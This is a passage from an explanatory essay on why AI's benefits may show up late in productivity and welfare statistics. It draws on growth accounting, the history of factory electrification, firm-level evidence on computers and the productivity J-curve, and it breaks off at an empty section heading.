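# Why the Benefits of AI May Show Up Late in the Statistics, and Why It Matters

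## What productivity and welfare statistics measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) has so far advanced much faster than its visible effect on the economy has grown. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and have solved several famous open problems in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, as an example of AI speeding up research. Yet nine in ten of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years.

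The national figures are harder to interpret. US output per hour of work rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), compared with an average of 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, nonetheless judged AI's effect on aggregate productivity small so far, because the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Economists saw a similar gap between the spread of computers and their measured effects in the 1980s. They still disagree about how to interpret such gaps, and much of the disagreement is about what the figures count.

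### Output, hours and the residual

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figure, adds consumer spending, investment, government spending and net exports (exports minus imports). BEA subtracts imports because people and firms spend part of their money on foreign goods, and the total would otherwise overstate US production (*What is GDP?*, 2020). If a US company buys a $1 million server from abroad, investment rises by $1 million, net exports fall by $1 million, and GDP does not change. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation.

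Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. If a bakery makes 200 loaves in ten hours of work, its labor productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If a bigger oven lets the same bakers make 250 loaves in the same time, labor productivity rises to 25, even though the bakers are no more skilled. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for growth in recorded labor and capital. If the bakers rearrange the kitchen and make more bread with the same oven in the same hours, TFP rises.

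Growth accounting splits output growth into these parts. The version that BLS sets out in the *Office of Productivity and Technology* chapter of its handbook goes back to a 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow. In slightly simplified form:

ΔY/Y = a × ΔK/K + (1 − a) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Y is real output, K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of TFP. Each fraction is a growth rate. The weight a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − a is the share that goes to workers.

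If capital receives 40% of income and workers 60%, and in one year output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, then capital contributes 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 percentage points of growth and labor 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. Together they contribute 2.2 of the 3 points, and the remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Output per hour grows by about 2% (3 minus 1). Of that, 0.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 from capital deepening, the increase in capital per hour worked.

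Statisticians calculate TFP as a remainder because they can't observe it directly, and the economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". Better technology raises it, but so do better management, economies of scale and the movement of workers to more efficient firms. When statisticians mismeasure an industry's output or inputs, the error carries over into its TFP, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. In the example above, an agency that missed half a percentage point of output growth would understate output growth by a sixth (2.5% instead of 3%) but TFP growth by more than half (0.3% instead of 0.8%).

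Weighting capital and labor by their shares of income also assumes that competitive markets pay each the value of what it adds, and that doubling all inputs exactly doubles output. The first assumption does not hold in an economy where a few firms can set their own prices.

AI affects more than one term in the equation. Servers and data centers are capital, so a building boom can raise labor productivity through capital deepening without changing TFP. A firm that finds a better way to use the same servers raises TFP. In practice the two effects are hard to separate, and Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that the statistics may count AI's gains under the wrong one.

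Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, trained staff and redesigned work processes. A hospital that spends a year teaching its nurses a new scheduling system gains a valuable asset. BLS counts software (which BEA began to treat as investment only in 1999), research and development, and artistic originals as capital, but not the nurses' training. The omission could matter a good deal for AI, because much of the spending on reorganization, training and new processes that makes a new technology productive falls outside the recorded categories. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that measured productivity therefore first understates and later overstates true productivity.

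They expect the effect to be largest for a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity, the standard example, lit homes, powered factory machines and made the refrigerator possible. Ordinary growth accounting works well enough for something like a better drill bit, which fits into the work a factory already does. But a general-purpose technology changes how the factory works, and the owner has to pay for that change before earning much return. Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to meet all three conditions for a general-purpose technology.

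### Why output and welfare differ

People usually judge how well off a country is by its real GDP per head, consumption and real wages, which together can be called measured welfare. GDP was not designed for this purpose, and AI makes it less suitable in several ways.

GDP includes investment when firms make it, whatever comes of it later. BEA, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), raised its estimate of annualized US growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending had been stronger than it first estimated. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributed the stronger business investment to the AI buildout and to software. Rainey reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that the first estimate already showed investment in computers and related equipment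 growing at an annual rate of 37.4%. If a data center opened in September and had served hardly anyone by the end of the quarter, nearly all of its contribution to GDP up to then would have come from building it, and the recorded growth for the quarter would remain even if the owner later found no customers.

Imports offset part of this. Many of the chips come from abroad, and Rainey noted that a surge in such imports weighed on the quarter's growth. AI's share of GDP growth is hard to measure because the national accounts have no separate line for it. Soto and colleagues approximated it using software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment, minus an allowance for net imports. They found a meaningful contribution between 2025 and early 2026, though imports offset much of the investment in quarters when they jumped. So AI can make GDP growth strong even when it has done little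 for anyone outside the construction and equipment trades.

GDP also misses things people value. It leaves out parents' care for their own children and volunteers' work because no money changes hands, and it largely omits free digital services for the same reason. Economists measure how much users benefit from such services by consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a monthly surplus of $30, none of which appears in consumer spending. If that person stops paying a tutor and uses the chatbot instead, GDP falls, though the person may well be better off.

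Extra free time is also a gain to most people, but it doesn't count as output. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study of browsing data from 200,000 US households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as travel planning and job hunting between 76% and 176% more efficient. People spent the time they saved with friends or watching television.

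Output can be hard to measure even when money changes hands. Statisticians often infer a service business's output from its revenue. If AI lets an accountant do the same tax return for half the price, and the price index misses the cut, the accountant appears to have produced half as much. Statistical agencies estimate government output mainly from what government pays its workers. This method builds in productivity growth close to zero, so BLS leaves government out of its main productivity series. If an AI system halved the errors in a public benefits office, the improvement would barely show up in the figures.

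Finally, GDP per head is an average, so it can rise even when most people's incomes don't. If ten people each earn $50,000 and one person's income doubles, average income rises by 10%. In the US, output per hour rose 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7%, according to BLS. Some of that gap may arise because BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices but adjusts output for the prices of what businesses sell. But the labor share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, was 52.7%, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. These figures don't establish that AI is the cause, but they do show that productivity can rise while most workers gain little, at least for a while.

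### Solow's remark and four views of AI

Thirty years after his paper on growth accounting, Solow wrote the sentence that economists now quote whenever a new technology fails to show up in the data: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." It comes from *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), his review in the New York Times Book Review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They had claimed that programmable automation was a revolution, but that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. His remark about computers was more a demand for evidence than a judgment of the technology. Productivity growth had slowed everywhere, including Japan, and he thought that anyone who announced a revolution should explain the slowdown.

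Highfill and Samuels count about 13 years from the remark to a consensus that information technology had contributed a great deal to US growth. The consensus formed partly because there were more computers and more years of data, and partly because the agencies had changed their methods, adopting better price indexes for computers and the new treatment of software.

Before that consensus formed, Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) grouped the proposed explanations into seven. They included the possibilities that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to matter, that they were less useful than people believed, that the statistics missed much of what they did, and that the gains would take time, as they had with electricity. Most of these positions recur in the debate about AI, which now has four main views.

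Some people expect AI to raise living standards substantially, but only after firms have reorganized their work around it. Others think people already enjoy much of the benefit in forms that GDP leaves out. A third group expects AI to improve too few tasks, by too little, to change national figures much even in the long run. A fourth expects AI to take over much of the slow work of adoption and invention, so that its benefits arrive far sooner than those of earlier technologies did.

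This last view has no counterpart in Triplett's list, since nobody in 1987 expected computers to redesign the offices that used them. The other views are old, and some are compatible. For example, a person can consistently hold that AI's largest benefits are years away and that the statistics miss some of those already here. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued in earlier work that optimism about a technology is also compatible with poor figures. Forecasts are about the future while statistics measure the past, so the two should differ most when an economy is restructuring.

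### Three kinds of delay

The word "delay" covers several situations. In one, the benefits do not yet exist. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system to handle claims, but for two years its staff run the old and new procedures side by side and settle no more claims per hour than before. The output the firm loses during the changeover is an adjustment cost, a real loss that better statistics would not remove.

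Suppose instead that the system works, and customers who used to wait a month for a decision now get one in an hour, for the same premium. Customers benefit, but real output looks the same as before unless statisticians adjust the price of insurance for the faster service. The benefit stays out of the figures until an agency changes its methods, as BEA did with software. That may never happen, so "delay" is a slightly optimistic term for the problem.

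Productivity statistics can register a gain that most people don't receive. An insurer might settle twice as many claims per hour, for example, while nearly all of the gain goes to shareholders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention "Engels' Pause", a half-century of the British industrial revolution in which industry grew while wages stagnated. Time alone may not end this kind of delay, since it depends on who has bargaining power and on how governments tax and spend.

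A firm can be in more than one of these situations at once. While the insurer is training its staff, its customers see no benefit yet. The training also builds an asset that will last for years, but the national accounts exclude it, so two years that were partly spent investing look wasted.

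## The case that benefits wait for reorganization: electricity and computers

American factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this history to answer Solow in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He wrote that 1900 was about as long after Edison's lamp (1879) and first central generating station (1881) as 1990 was after the first memory chips and microprocessors. In 1900, electric light had reached only 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Someone at the time could have made Solow's remark about dynamos, or electric generators. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) extends the comparison to AI.

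David argues that a factory owner gained little by putting a motor where the steam engine had been. The large gains came from rebuilding the factory around what motors made possible, and few owners had reason to do that while the old factory still worked.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) uses engineers' accounts from the time to reconstruct the change. In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts, and from there to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use, and all work stopped if the engine broke down. Turning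 the shafts took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

The first factories to electrify replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but nobody on the factory floor worked differently. A large factory without a cheap source of current often had no reason to switch, because in the early 1890s a big steam engine still drove machinery more cheaply.

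Some firms then adopted "group drive," in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, ran 43 motors this way. A manager could shut down one shop while another worked late, and could put machines that did related jobs in the same room. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a finished product. Even a 25% saving therefore lowered total cost by less than 1%, so electricity would have seemed a modest improvement to anyone who looked only at the coal bill.

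"Unit drive" put a motor on each machine and removed the overhead shafts. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as under group drive, and installation usually cost somewhat more. But the owner could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could travel where the belts had been. Operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to shift a belt, and the firm could add a wing without rehanging shafts. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so builders could put up lighter, single-story factories.

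In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering at Columbia University, summarized what manufacturers had reported after switching to electric driving. Output had often risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. These reports came from firms that were pleased with their new equipment, and Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so they probably flatter the technology. The national figures turned much later. Devine sets the spread of motors beside productivity indexes for US manufacturing, in which 1879 equals 100:

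| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell by almost a third and then more than recovered. Part of the fall fits David's account, since factories using group drive often added motors to the equipment they already had, which raised their capital much more than their output. But output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879, before there were motors to add, so electrification can't be the whole reason.

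The break is sharpest in total factor productivity (TFP). David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. David (1990) statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growth of motors that drove individual machines. The link rests on a proxy, because nobody collected national figures on how many factories had adopted unit drive or rearranged their floors. Partly because engineers were still arguing about unit drive in 1926, Devine infers that it became the usual method only after the First World War.

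### Why owners waited

By the early 1900s many engineers understood the advantages of unit drive. David attributed most of the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", and an example shows why the delay could be rational. Suppose an old steam-powered mill spends $100 on wages, materials and fuel for each bale of cloth. A new electric mill would spend only $80, but its owner must also recover $30 a bale for the building and machines, for a total of $110. A new steam mill would have to recover the same $30, for a total of $130, so a newcomer builds the electric one. The owner of the old mill has already paid for it, so switching would raise the cost of a bale from $100 to $110, and the owner keeps the old mill. Electricity therefore spreads only as fast as old mills wear out or rising demand makes new ones worth building.

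Factory owners also depended on other people's investments. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only about 30% of their product lines to unit drive. Cheap power came later still, after about 1914, when regional utilities with bigger power stations and falling prices took over most of the supply. In 1909 manufacturers had generated 64% of the electricity for their motors themselves. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to lay out an electric factory, one site at a time. Some utilities tried to speed up electrification. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering and installation for free.

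David and Wright, writing nine years after David's first paper, thought that technology alone could not explain the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers had a strong reason to use less labor just as the electric factory gave them a way to do it. They hired more carefully and tried to keep their workers. High schools were producing graduates who could read instructions and adapt as routines kept changing.

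British factories also electrified, mostly later than American ones and then faster. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing used electric power about as widely as American manufacturing did. Its TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, well short of the American surge. Britain had a difficult decade for other reasons, including an overvalued pound, but David and Wright think management and schooling also explain some of the gap. This fits the delay view, which holds that the gains depend on what firms and governments do around the technology, so a country can adopt a technology fully and still get much less from it than another.

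Both authors warned against using the history as a timetable. It shows that large benefits can follow twenty years of poor figures, but a disappointing technology would produce the same figures. Critics add that such comparisons pick only technologies that succeeded. How long the wait for AI's benefits has been also depends on the starting date. Late 2026 is four years after the release of ChatGPT and fourteen years after the image-recognition results that set off the current wave of AI research, and neither wait is long by the standard of the dynamo.

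### The computer slowdown and the surge

Computers are the second case, and economists have much better data on them. Productivity growth began to fall sharply before most offices had a computer. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3% between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8% between 1988 and 1996. TFP growth was close to zero in that last period. The delay view explains why heavy spending on computers failed to raise productivity growth, but not why growth fell in the first place.

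David thought that offices had used personal computers much as the early electric factories had used motors. In the 1970s manufacturers sold machines designed for single jobs, such as producing contracts or insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers displaced these machines during the 1980s, and employees used them to make better-looking documents and slides while their firms stayed organized as before. Writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file formats, backups and calls to technical support. Workers could do more, and some of their work was plainly better, but few firms had asked whether the letter was still necessary. David had no measurements of how much time this extra work took, so his account is best read as a plausible explanation of why the gains were slow.

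Productivity growth then surged, which vindicated David's optimism, though the surge lasted only about a decade. US output per hour grew 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004, but 1.3% a year between 2005 and 2016, according to earlier work on AI by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. The surge from electricity had faded too. TFP growth in US manufacturing fell from 5.3% a year in the 1920s to about 2% between 1929 and 1937, though that period includes the worst of the Depression. If the gains come from reorganization, a later slowdown is not surprising, because a firm can rearrange its factory around the motor only once. Output per hour stays higher than it would have been, but it rises more slowly than it did during the reorganization.

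### Evidence from firms

Researchers can test whether reorganization made the difference by comparing firms that reorganized with firms that did not. National figures provide too few numbers to distinguish between competing explanations of the 1990s.

*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) describes a medical products manufacturer, under the pseudonym MacroMed, that bought computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products and changed pay, job responsibilities and scheduling to match. The results were disappointing. Workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine to change products, and the new machines were flexible enough for them to keep working that way, which defeated the purpose of buying them. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked young staff, and productivity rose so much that the company had the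 factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. Rivals could buy similar machines, but they would have had to work out the new working practices themselves. A company that gives its staff an AI assistant in 2026 but leaves every form and approval as it was may be where MacroMed was before the move.

The best statistical evidence for a delay is in *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003), which studied 527 large US firms between 1987 and 1994. The paper used growth accounting to test whether firms that added more computers had faster productivity growth, measuring both changes over periods of different lengths. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as would be expected from an ordinary investment of the same cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer that the short-run figure reflects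 the computers themselves, while the long-run figure also reflects the new processes, training and organization that firms gradually built around them, which their accounts mostly did not record as investment.

Part of the increase could be a statistical artifact. Records of how many computers a firm owns contain errors. Over one year, these errors can be large compared with the true change and hide much of any real relationship. Over seven years, the true change is bigger and the errors matter less, so the estimated effect of computers would rise somewhat even if nothing had been delayed. The data also cover only large firms and end just before the national surge. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if computers had their full effect from the day they arrived.

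A second worry is that well-run firms buy more computers and would have done better anyway. Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite research showing that manufacturing plants that adopted advanced technology had often been more productive beforehand. When they tried to correct for such effects, the estimated benefit of computers usually went up, although they concede that good tools for the correction were scarce. They also used a survey of about 400 large firms to study how work was organized. Firms above the median in both computer use and the delegation of decisions to employees and teams were on average 5% more productive than firms above it in only one. That difference would be expected if computers and delegation were worth more together than apart.

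Productivity surged in the US after 1995 but not in Europe, although European firms could buy the same information technology (IT). *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) investigated why by comparing firms that operated in the same countries under different management. American-owned multinationals in Europe got more productivity out of their IT than other multinationals there, particularly in the industries behind the US surge. Since these American-owned firms were operating in Europe, this suggests that the US advantage did not come from American customers, land or regulation. European establishments' IT also became more productive after American multinationals took them over, but not after takeovers by multinationals from elsewhere.

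The takeovers are the most persuasive evidence because they compare the same establishment before and after a change of owner. American buyers may have been better at choosing establishments with room to improve, but the comparison with other foreign buyers makes it less likely that any change of owner would have had the same effect. Using a survey of management practices, the paper attributes most of the American advantage to "tougher" management of people, including how a firm promotes good employees and deals with poor ones. This suggests that the same computers were worth more to firms that managed people this way. Such practices are slow to copy, though the evidence doesn't measure how long reorganization takes.

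### Were computers too few, or the gains too narrow?

Some economists thought there was never much of a paradox. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that computers were too small a part of the economy to move its growth rate. According to Sichel's later figures, which David reports, computer hardware grew by about 17% a year between 1987 and 1993 and earned 0.9% of national income, so it contributed about 0.15 percentage points of growth a year (0.17 × 0.9). Software grew by 15% a year and earned 0.7%, which adds about 0.1 points. The total, roughly a quarter of a point, was too small to offset a slowdown of nearly two points.

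This argument gained support as computers became more common. Brynjolfsson and Hitt note that several growth accounting studies, including one by Oliner and Sichel, found that computers contributed 1.0 to 1.1 percentage points a year to growth by the second half of the 1990s, up from 0.3 in the 1970s and 1980s. Growth accounting can produce this result from the increase in equipment alone, without any reorganization. On this account, the benefits came late because computers took time to accumulate.

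David accepted the arithmetic but objected that it left the collapse of TFP growth unexplained. The arithmetic also assumes that computers earn only a normal return, so it could not have detected an unusually high one. The seven-year results for firms are another problem for the small-share explanation, because if only quantity matters, a dollar's worth of computers should contribute about the same in its first year as in its seventh. Still, the two accounts are compatible, and both are probably partly right. Computers provided less than 1% of the services of US business equipment in 1979 and about 14% in 1990, so for much of the period firms had little computing to reorganize around.

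Robert Gordon raised a different objection once the surge had begun. He accepted that productivity was growing very fast in the industries that made computers, but saw little sign of it in the industries that used them. In 1997 Americans spent about 1.4% of GDP on computer hardware, and its price, adjusted for quality, was falling by about 25% a year. By a rough calculation, the same spending bought enough extra computing power each year to add about 0.35 percentage points to real growth, however buyers used it. If Gordon was right, the productivity gains of the 1990s came mainly from making better computers, and they offer little support for expecting large gains from reorganizing offices.

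One reply is that the split between makers and users depends heavily on price indexes. Suppose an insurer spends the same amount on computers every year while their price halves. The national accounts record that it now uses twice as much computing, so it must produce more insurance to keep its TFP from falling. A user whose TFP is flat has therefore turned the additional computing into extra output. If statisticians overstate the fall in computer prices, they credit the makers with productivity gains that belong to the users, although the total for the economy is the same.

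Direct evidence also comes from businesses that use computers. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, compares manufacturing sectors that invested heavily in computers with those that did not. Before 1973, output per hour grew slightly more slowly in the heavy investors, at 2.8% a year against 3.1%. Between 1990 and 1996 it grew by 5.7% a year in the heavy investors and 2.6% in the others. Kevin Stiroh reported in 2002 that, across the wider economy in the late 1990s, productivity growth also sped up significantly more in the industries that used IT most heavily. Both comparisons use output per hour, which rises when workers simply have more equipment, whereas Gordon's doubts were mainly about TFP. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity* cites one firm with the kind of TFP gain he found lacking, a wholesaler that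 reorganized its stock around a computer system and raised its TFP by more than 9% a quarter. Its total inventory hardly changed, because it used the space it saved to carry more products, so a less careful study might have missed most of the gain.

Productivity growth after 2000 also counts against the narrowest version of Gordon's argument. Firms cut their spending on computers after the dot-com crash, yet productivity kept growing quickly for several more years, which is easier to explain if firms were still learning to use what they had already bought. But Gordon was right to doubt that the surge would last, as it was over by the middle of the decade.

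### When output grows and wages do not

Unlike these two delays in output, Engels' pause was a delay in wage growth. The economic historian Robert Allen named it in a 2009 paper after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Gregory Clark's wage estimates show larger gains for workers, so historians still dispute how complete the pause was.

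In Allen's explanation, the new machines and the cities around them required a great deal of capital, which was scarce, so its owners took a growing share of income. These owners also saved and invested the most, and over time their profits paid for enough capital to raise ordinary workers' output and employers' demand for them. Real wages grew faster than output per worker between 1840 and 1900, but this recovery came too late to help a British weaver who had started work in 1800. American industrial workers in the 1920s did not have to wait, because their wages had already jumped by the start of the decade, when the electric factory was only beginning to bring gains.

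## How unrecorded investment distorts productivity figures

Suppose 100 workers at a firm make 100 units each year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign how the firm works, and output falls to 90 units a year. Since the firm still pays 100 workers, its measured productivity falls by 10%. In the third year the ten return to production, and with the new process the 100 workers make 104 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16%, although the firm seems to have added no staff or equipment.

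Most of this slump and boom disappears if the accounts include the new process. In each of the first two years, the firm made 90 units of its product and did ten workers' worth of redesign. Valued at cost, the redesign added another ten units a year, so total output stayed at 100 and productivity did not fall. From the third year on, the process is capital that cost 20 units to build. If such capital normally earns 20% a year before wear and tear, it should yield four units a year, which is what the firm gained, so TFP never changed.

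If output had risen to 110 units instead, four of the extra ten would still be the return on the redesign, and the other six would be a true gain in TFP. If the redesign had produced nothing useful, the firm would really have lost the ten units a year, and the measured slump would have been correct. The output figures for the first two years are the same in all these cases.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson compares the redesign to constructing an office building. Standard accounting would count the building as output, but when the same employees build a better organization, it counts only their wages, as an expense. Syverson and his co-authors named the resulting dip and rise in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

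### From one firm to a formula

The firm in the example bought nothing, but firms usually reorganize around something they have bought. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use this link to estimate what the accounts leave out. They assume, for example, that for each dollar a firm spends on computers, it invests a certain amount in training, procedures and know-how.

Let z be the market price of a unit of recorded investment, and let λ (lambda) be what that unit is worth to the firm once it is in place, including the unrecorded assets built alongside it. The ratio λ/z is the intangible multiplier. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and ends up with assets worth $3 million, the multiplier is 3, and the firm has λ/z − 1 = 2 dollars of unrecorded assets for each dollar of recorded investment.

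Hidden investment is output that statisticians miss. If I is the quantity of recorded investment and Y is recorded output, hidden investment equals (λ/z − 1) × zI/Y as a share of output. An item adds its share of output times its own growth rate to total growth, so the statistics miss this much output growth:

(λ/z − 1) × zI/Y × ΔI/I

Statisticians also miss an input, the skills and procedures that firms have already built. Growth accounting weights each input by the share of income it earns. Output must equal income, so adding hidden output to the accounts adds the same amount of income. The accounts already include all wages, so the additional income must belong to the owners of capital. Hidden capital therefore has the same weight as hidden investment. If K is the stock of hidden capital, the missed input growth is (λ/z − 1) × zI/Y × ΔK/K.

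TFP growth is output growth minus the contribution of inputs, so the error is the difference between the two:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = (λ/z − 1) × zI/Y × (ΔI/I − ΔK/K)

Economists calculate this for each type of capital and add up the results. The formula makes the usual assumptions of growth accounting, including competitive markets, and also assumes that hidden assets grow at the same rate as recorded ones.

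Suppose a new technology has a multiplier of 3 and investment in it makes up 2% of output. Investment is growing by 30% a year and the stock by 10%. The error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.008, so the statistics understate TFP growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. This is large compared with measured US TFP growth, which averaged only 0.4% a year between 2005 and 2017. Years later, investment makes up 3% of output and is growing by 3% a year, while the stock is growing by 8%. The error is now 2 × 0.03 × (−0.05) = −0.003, so the statistics overstate TFP growth by 0.3 percentage points a year.

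The error in the productivity figures can change sign without any fall in spending. A firm might have $100 of computers, 15% of which wear out each year. If it buys $25 of new ones, its stock grows by 10%. If its purchases then rise by 30% a year for two years, the stock grows by more than 18% in the second. If purchases rise by only 3% the year after that, the stock still grows by about 14%. The error reverses because investment is now growing more slowly than the stock, even though the firm is spending more than ever.

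In a steady state, where hidden investment and the stock of hidden assets grow at the same rate, measured TFP growth is correct and there is no J-curve. The accounts still omit the hidden assets. With a multiplier of 3 and a 3% share, they would leave out investment worth 6% of recorded output every year. But the hidden output and the hidden input grow equally fast, so omitting them does not distort TFP growth.

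The later overstatement can also be smaller and last longer than the understatement. If TFP growth is understated by 0.8 percentage points a year for five years, the measured level of TFP ends up about 4% too low. An overstatement of 0.3 points a year would need more than 13 years to close that gap, and it would be hard to notice because measured TFP growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

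### Estimating the multiplier from share prices

Nobody records λ, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. Investors will pay for anything they expect to produce profits, whether or not it appears on a balance sheet. Say a firm owns $100 million of buildings and $10 million of computers, and its shares and debt are together worth $130 million. If investors value the buildings at $100 million, they must value the computers, and whatever the firm has built around them, at $30 million, which makes the multiplier 3. A single firm may be valuable for some other reason, such as a popular brand, so economists compare many firms and estimate how much market value goes with each additional dollar of each type of asset.

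The 2018 draft of the J-curve paper did this for research and development (R&D), using more than 665,000 records of listed US firms from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1.02 of market value, and each dollar of accumulated R&D with $2.36 to $2.98. When the draft added a rough measure of organizational capital, based on firms' selling and administrative costs, the R&D figure dropped to about $2. Evidently, some of the value first attributed to R&D came from other assets that research-heavy firms also had. A multiplier therefore depends on which other assets economists can measure and include.

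The draft had no comparable data on individual firms for computers and software, so it relied on a 2002 estimate by Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value. The standard error was about $4, so the true figure could plausibly be from $4 to $20. The draft used $10 in its main calculations and also showed results for smaller values. The results for hardware and software are therefore much less certain than those for R&D.

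R&D had a great deal of hidden capital but almost no effect on measured productivity growth, because firms had invested in it at a steady pace for decades. Hardware caused a noticeable understatement of productivity growth in the 1990s, but by 2016 hardware investment had slowed so much that the draft found a small overstatement of about 0.2 points a year. Software had the largest effect. Investment in it grew faster than the stock for most of the period after 1990, and in the draft it raised the level of TFP about four times as much as hardware did.

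Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in their 2021 paper that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017, after adjusting for unrecorded investment tied to hardware and software. An earlier draft, which also adjusted for R&D, put the gap at 22%. Even the lower estimate implies that American firms had built trillions of dollars of assets that the national accounts left out.

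But the hidden output consisted of trained staff and redesigned work, which households can't consume. The correction means the economy produced more than the statistics showed, not that people were living 15.9% better. People benefit only when the hidden assets help firms make more or better goods and services, and much of that later output is counted in GDP as usual.

The J-curve also fails to explain the event that made many economists doubt digital technology, the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. The draft compares average annual TFP growth before and after:

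| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Adjusted for hidden capital | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 points |

The adjustment raises growth in both periods, but more in the first, so the slowdown becomes larger. Software investment was growing especially fast in the late 1990s, when the statistics understated TFP growth by as much as 1.6 percentage points a year. The draft holds the multiplier constant. If a dollar of software required much more reorganization in 2015 than in 1998, the adjusted slowdown would be smaller, but the draft contains no direct evidence of such a change.

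### When share prices are wrong

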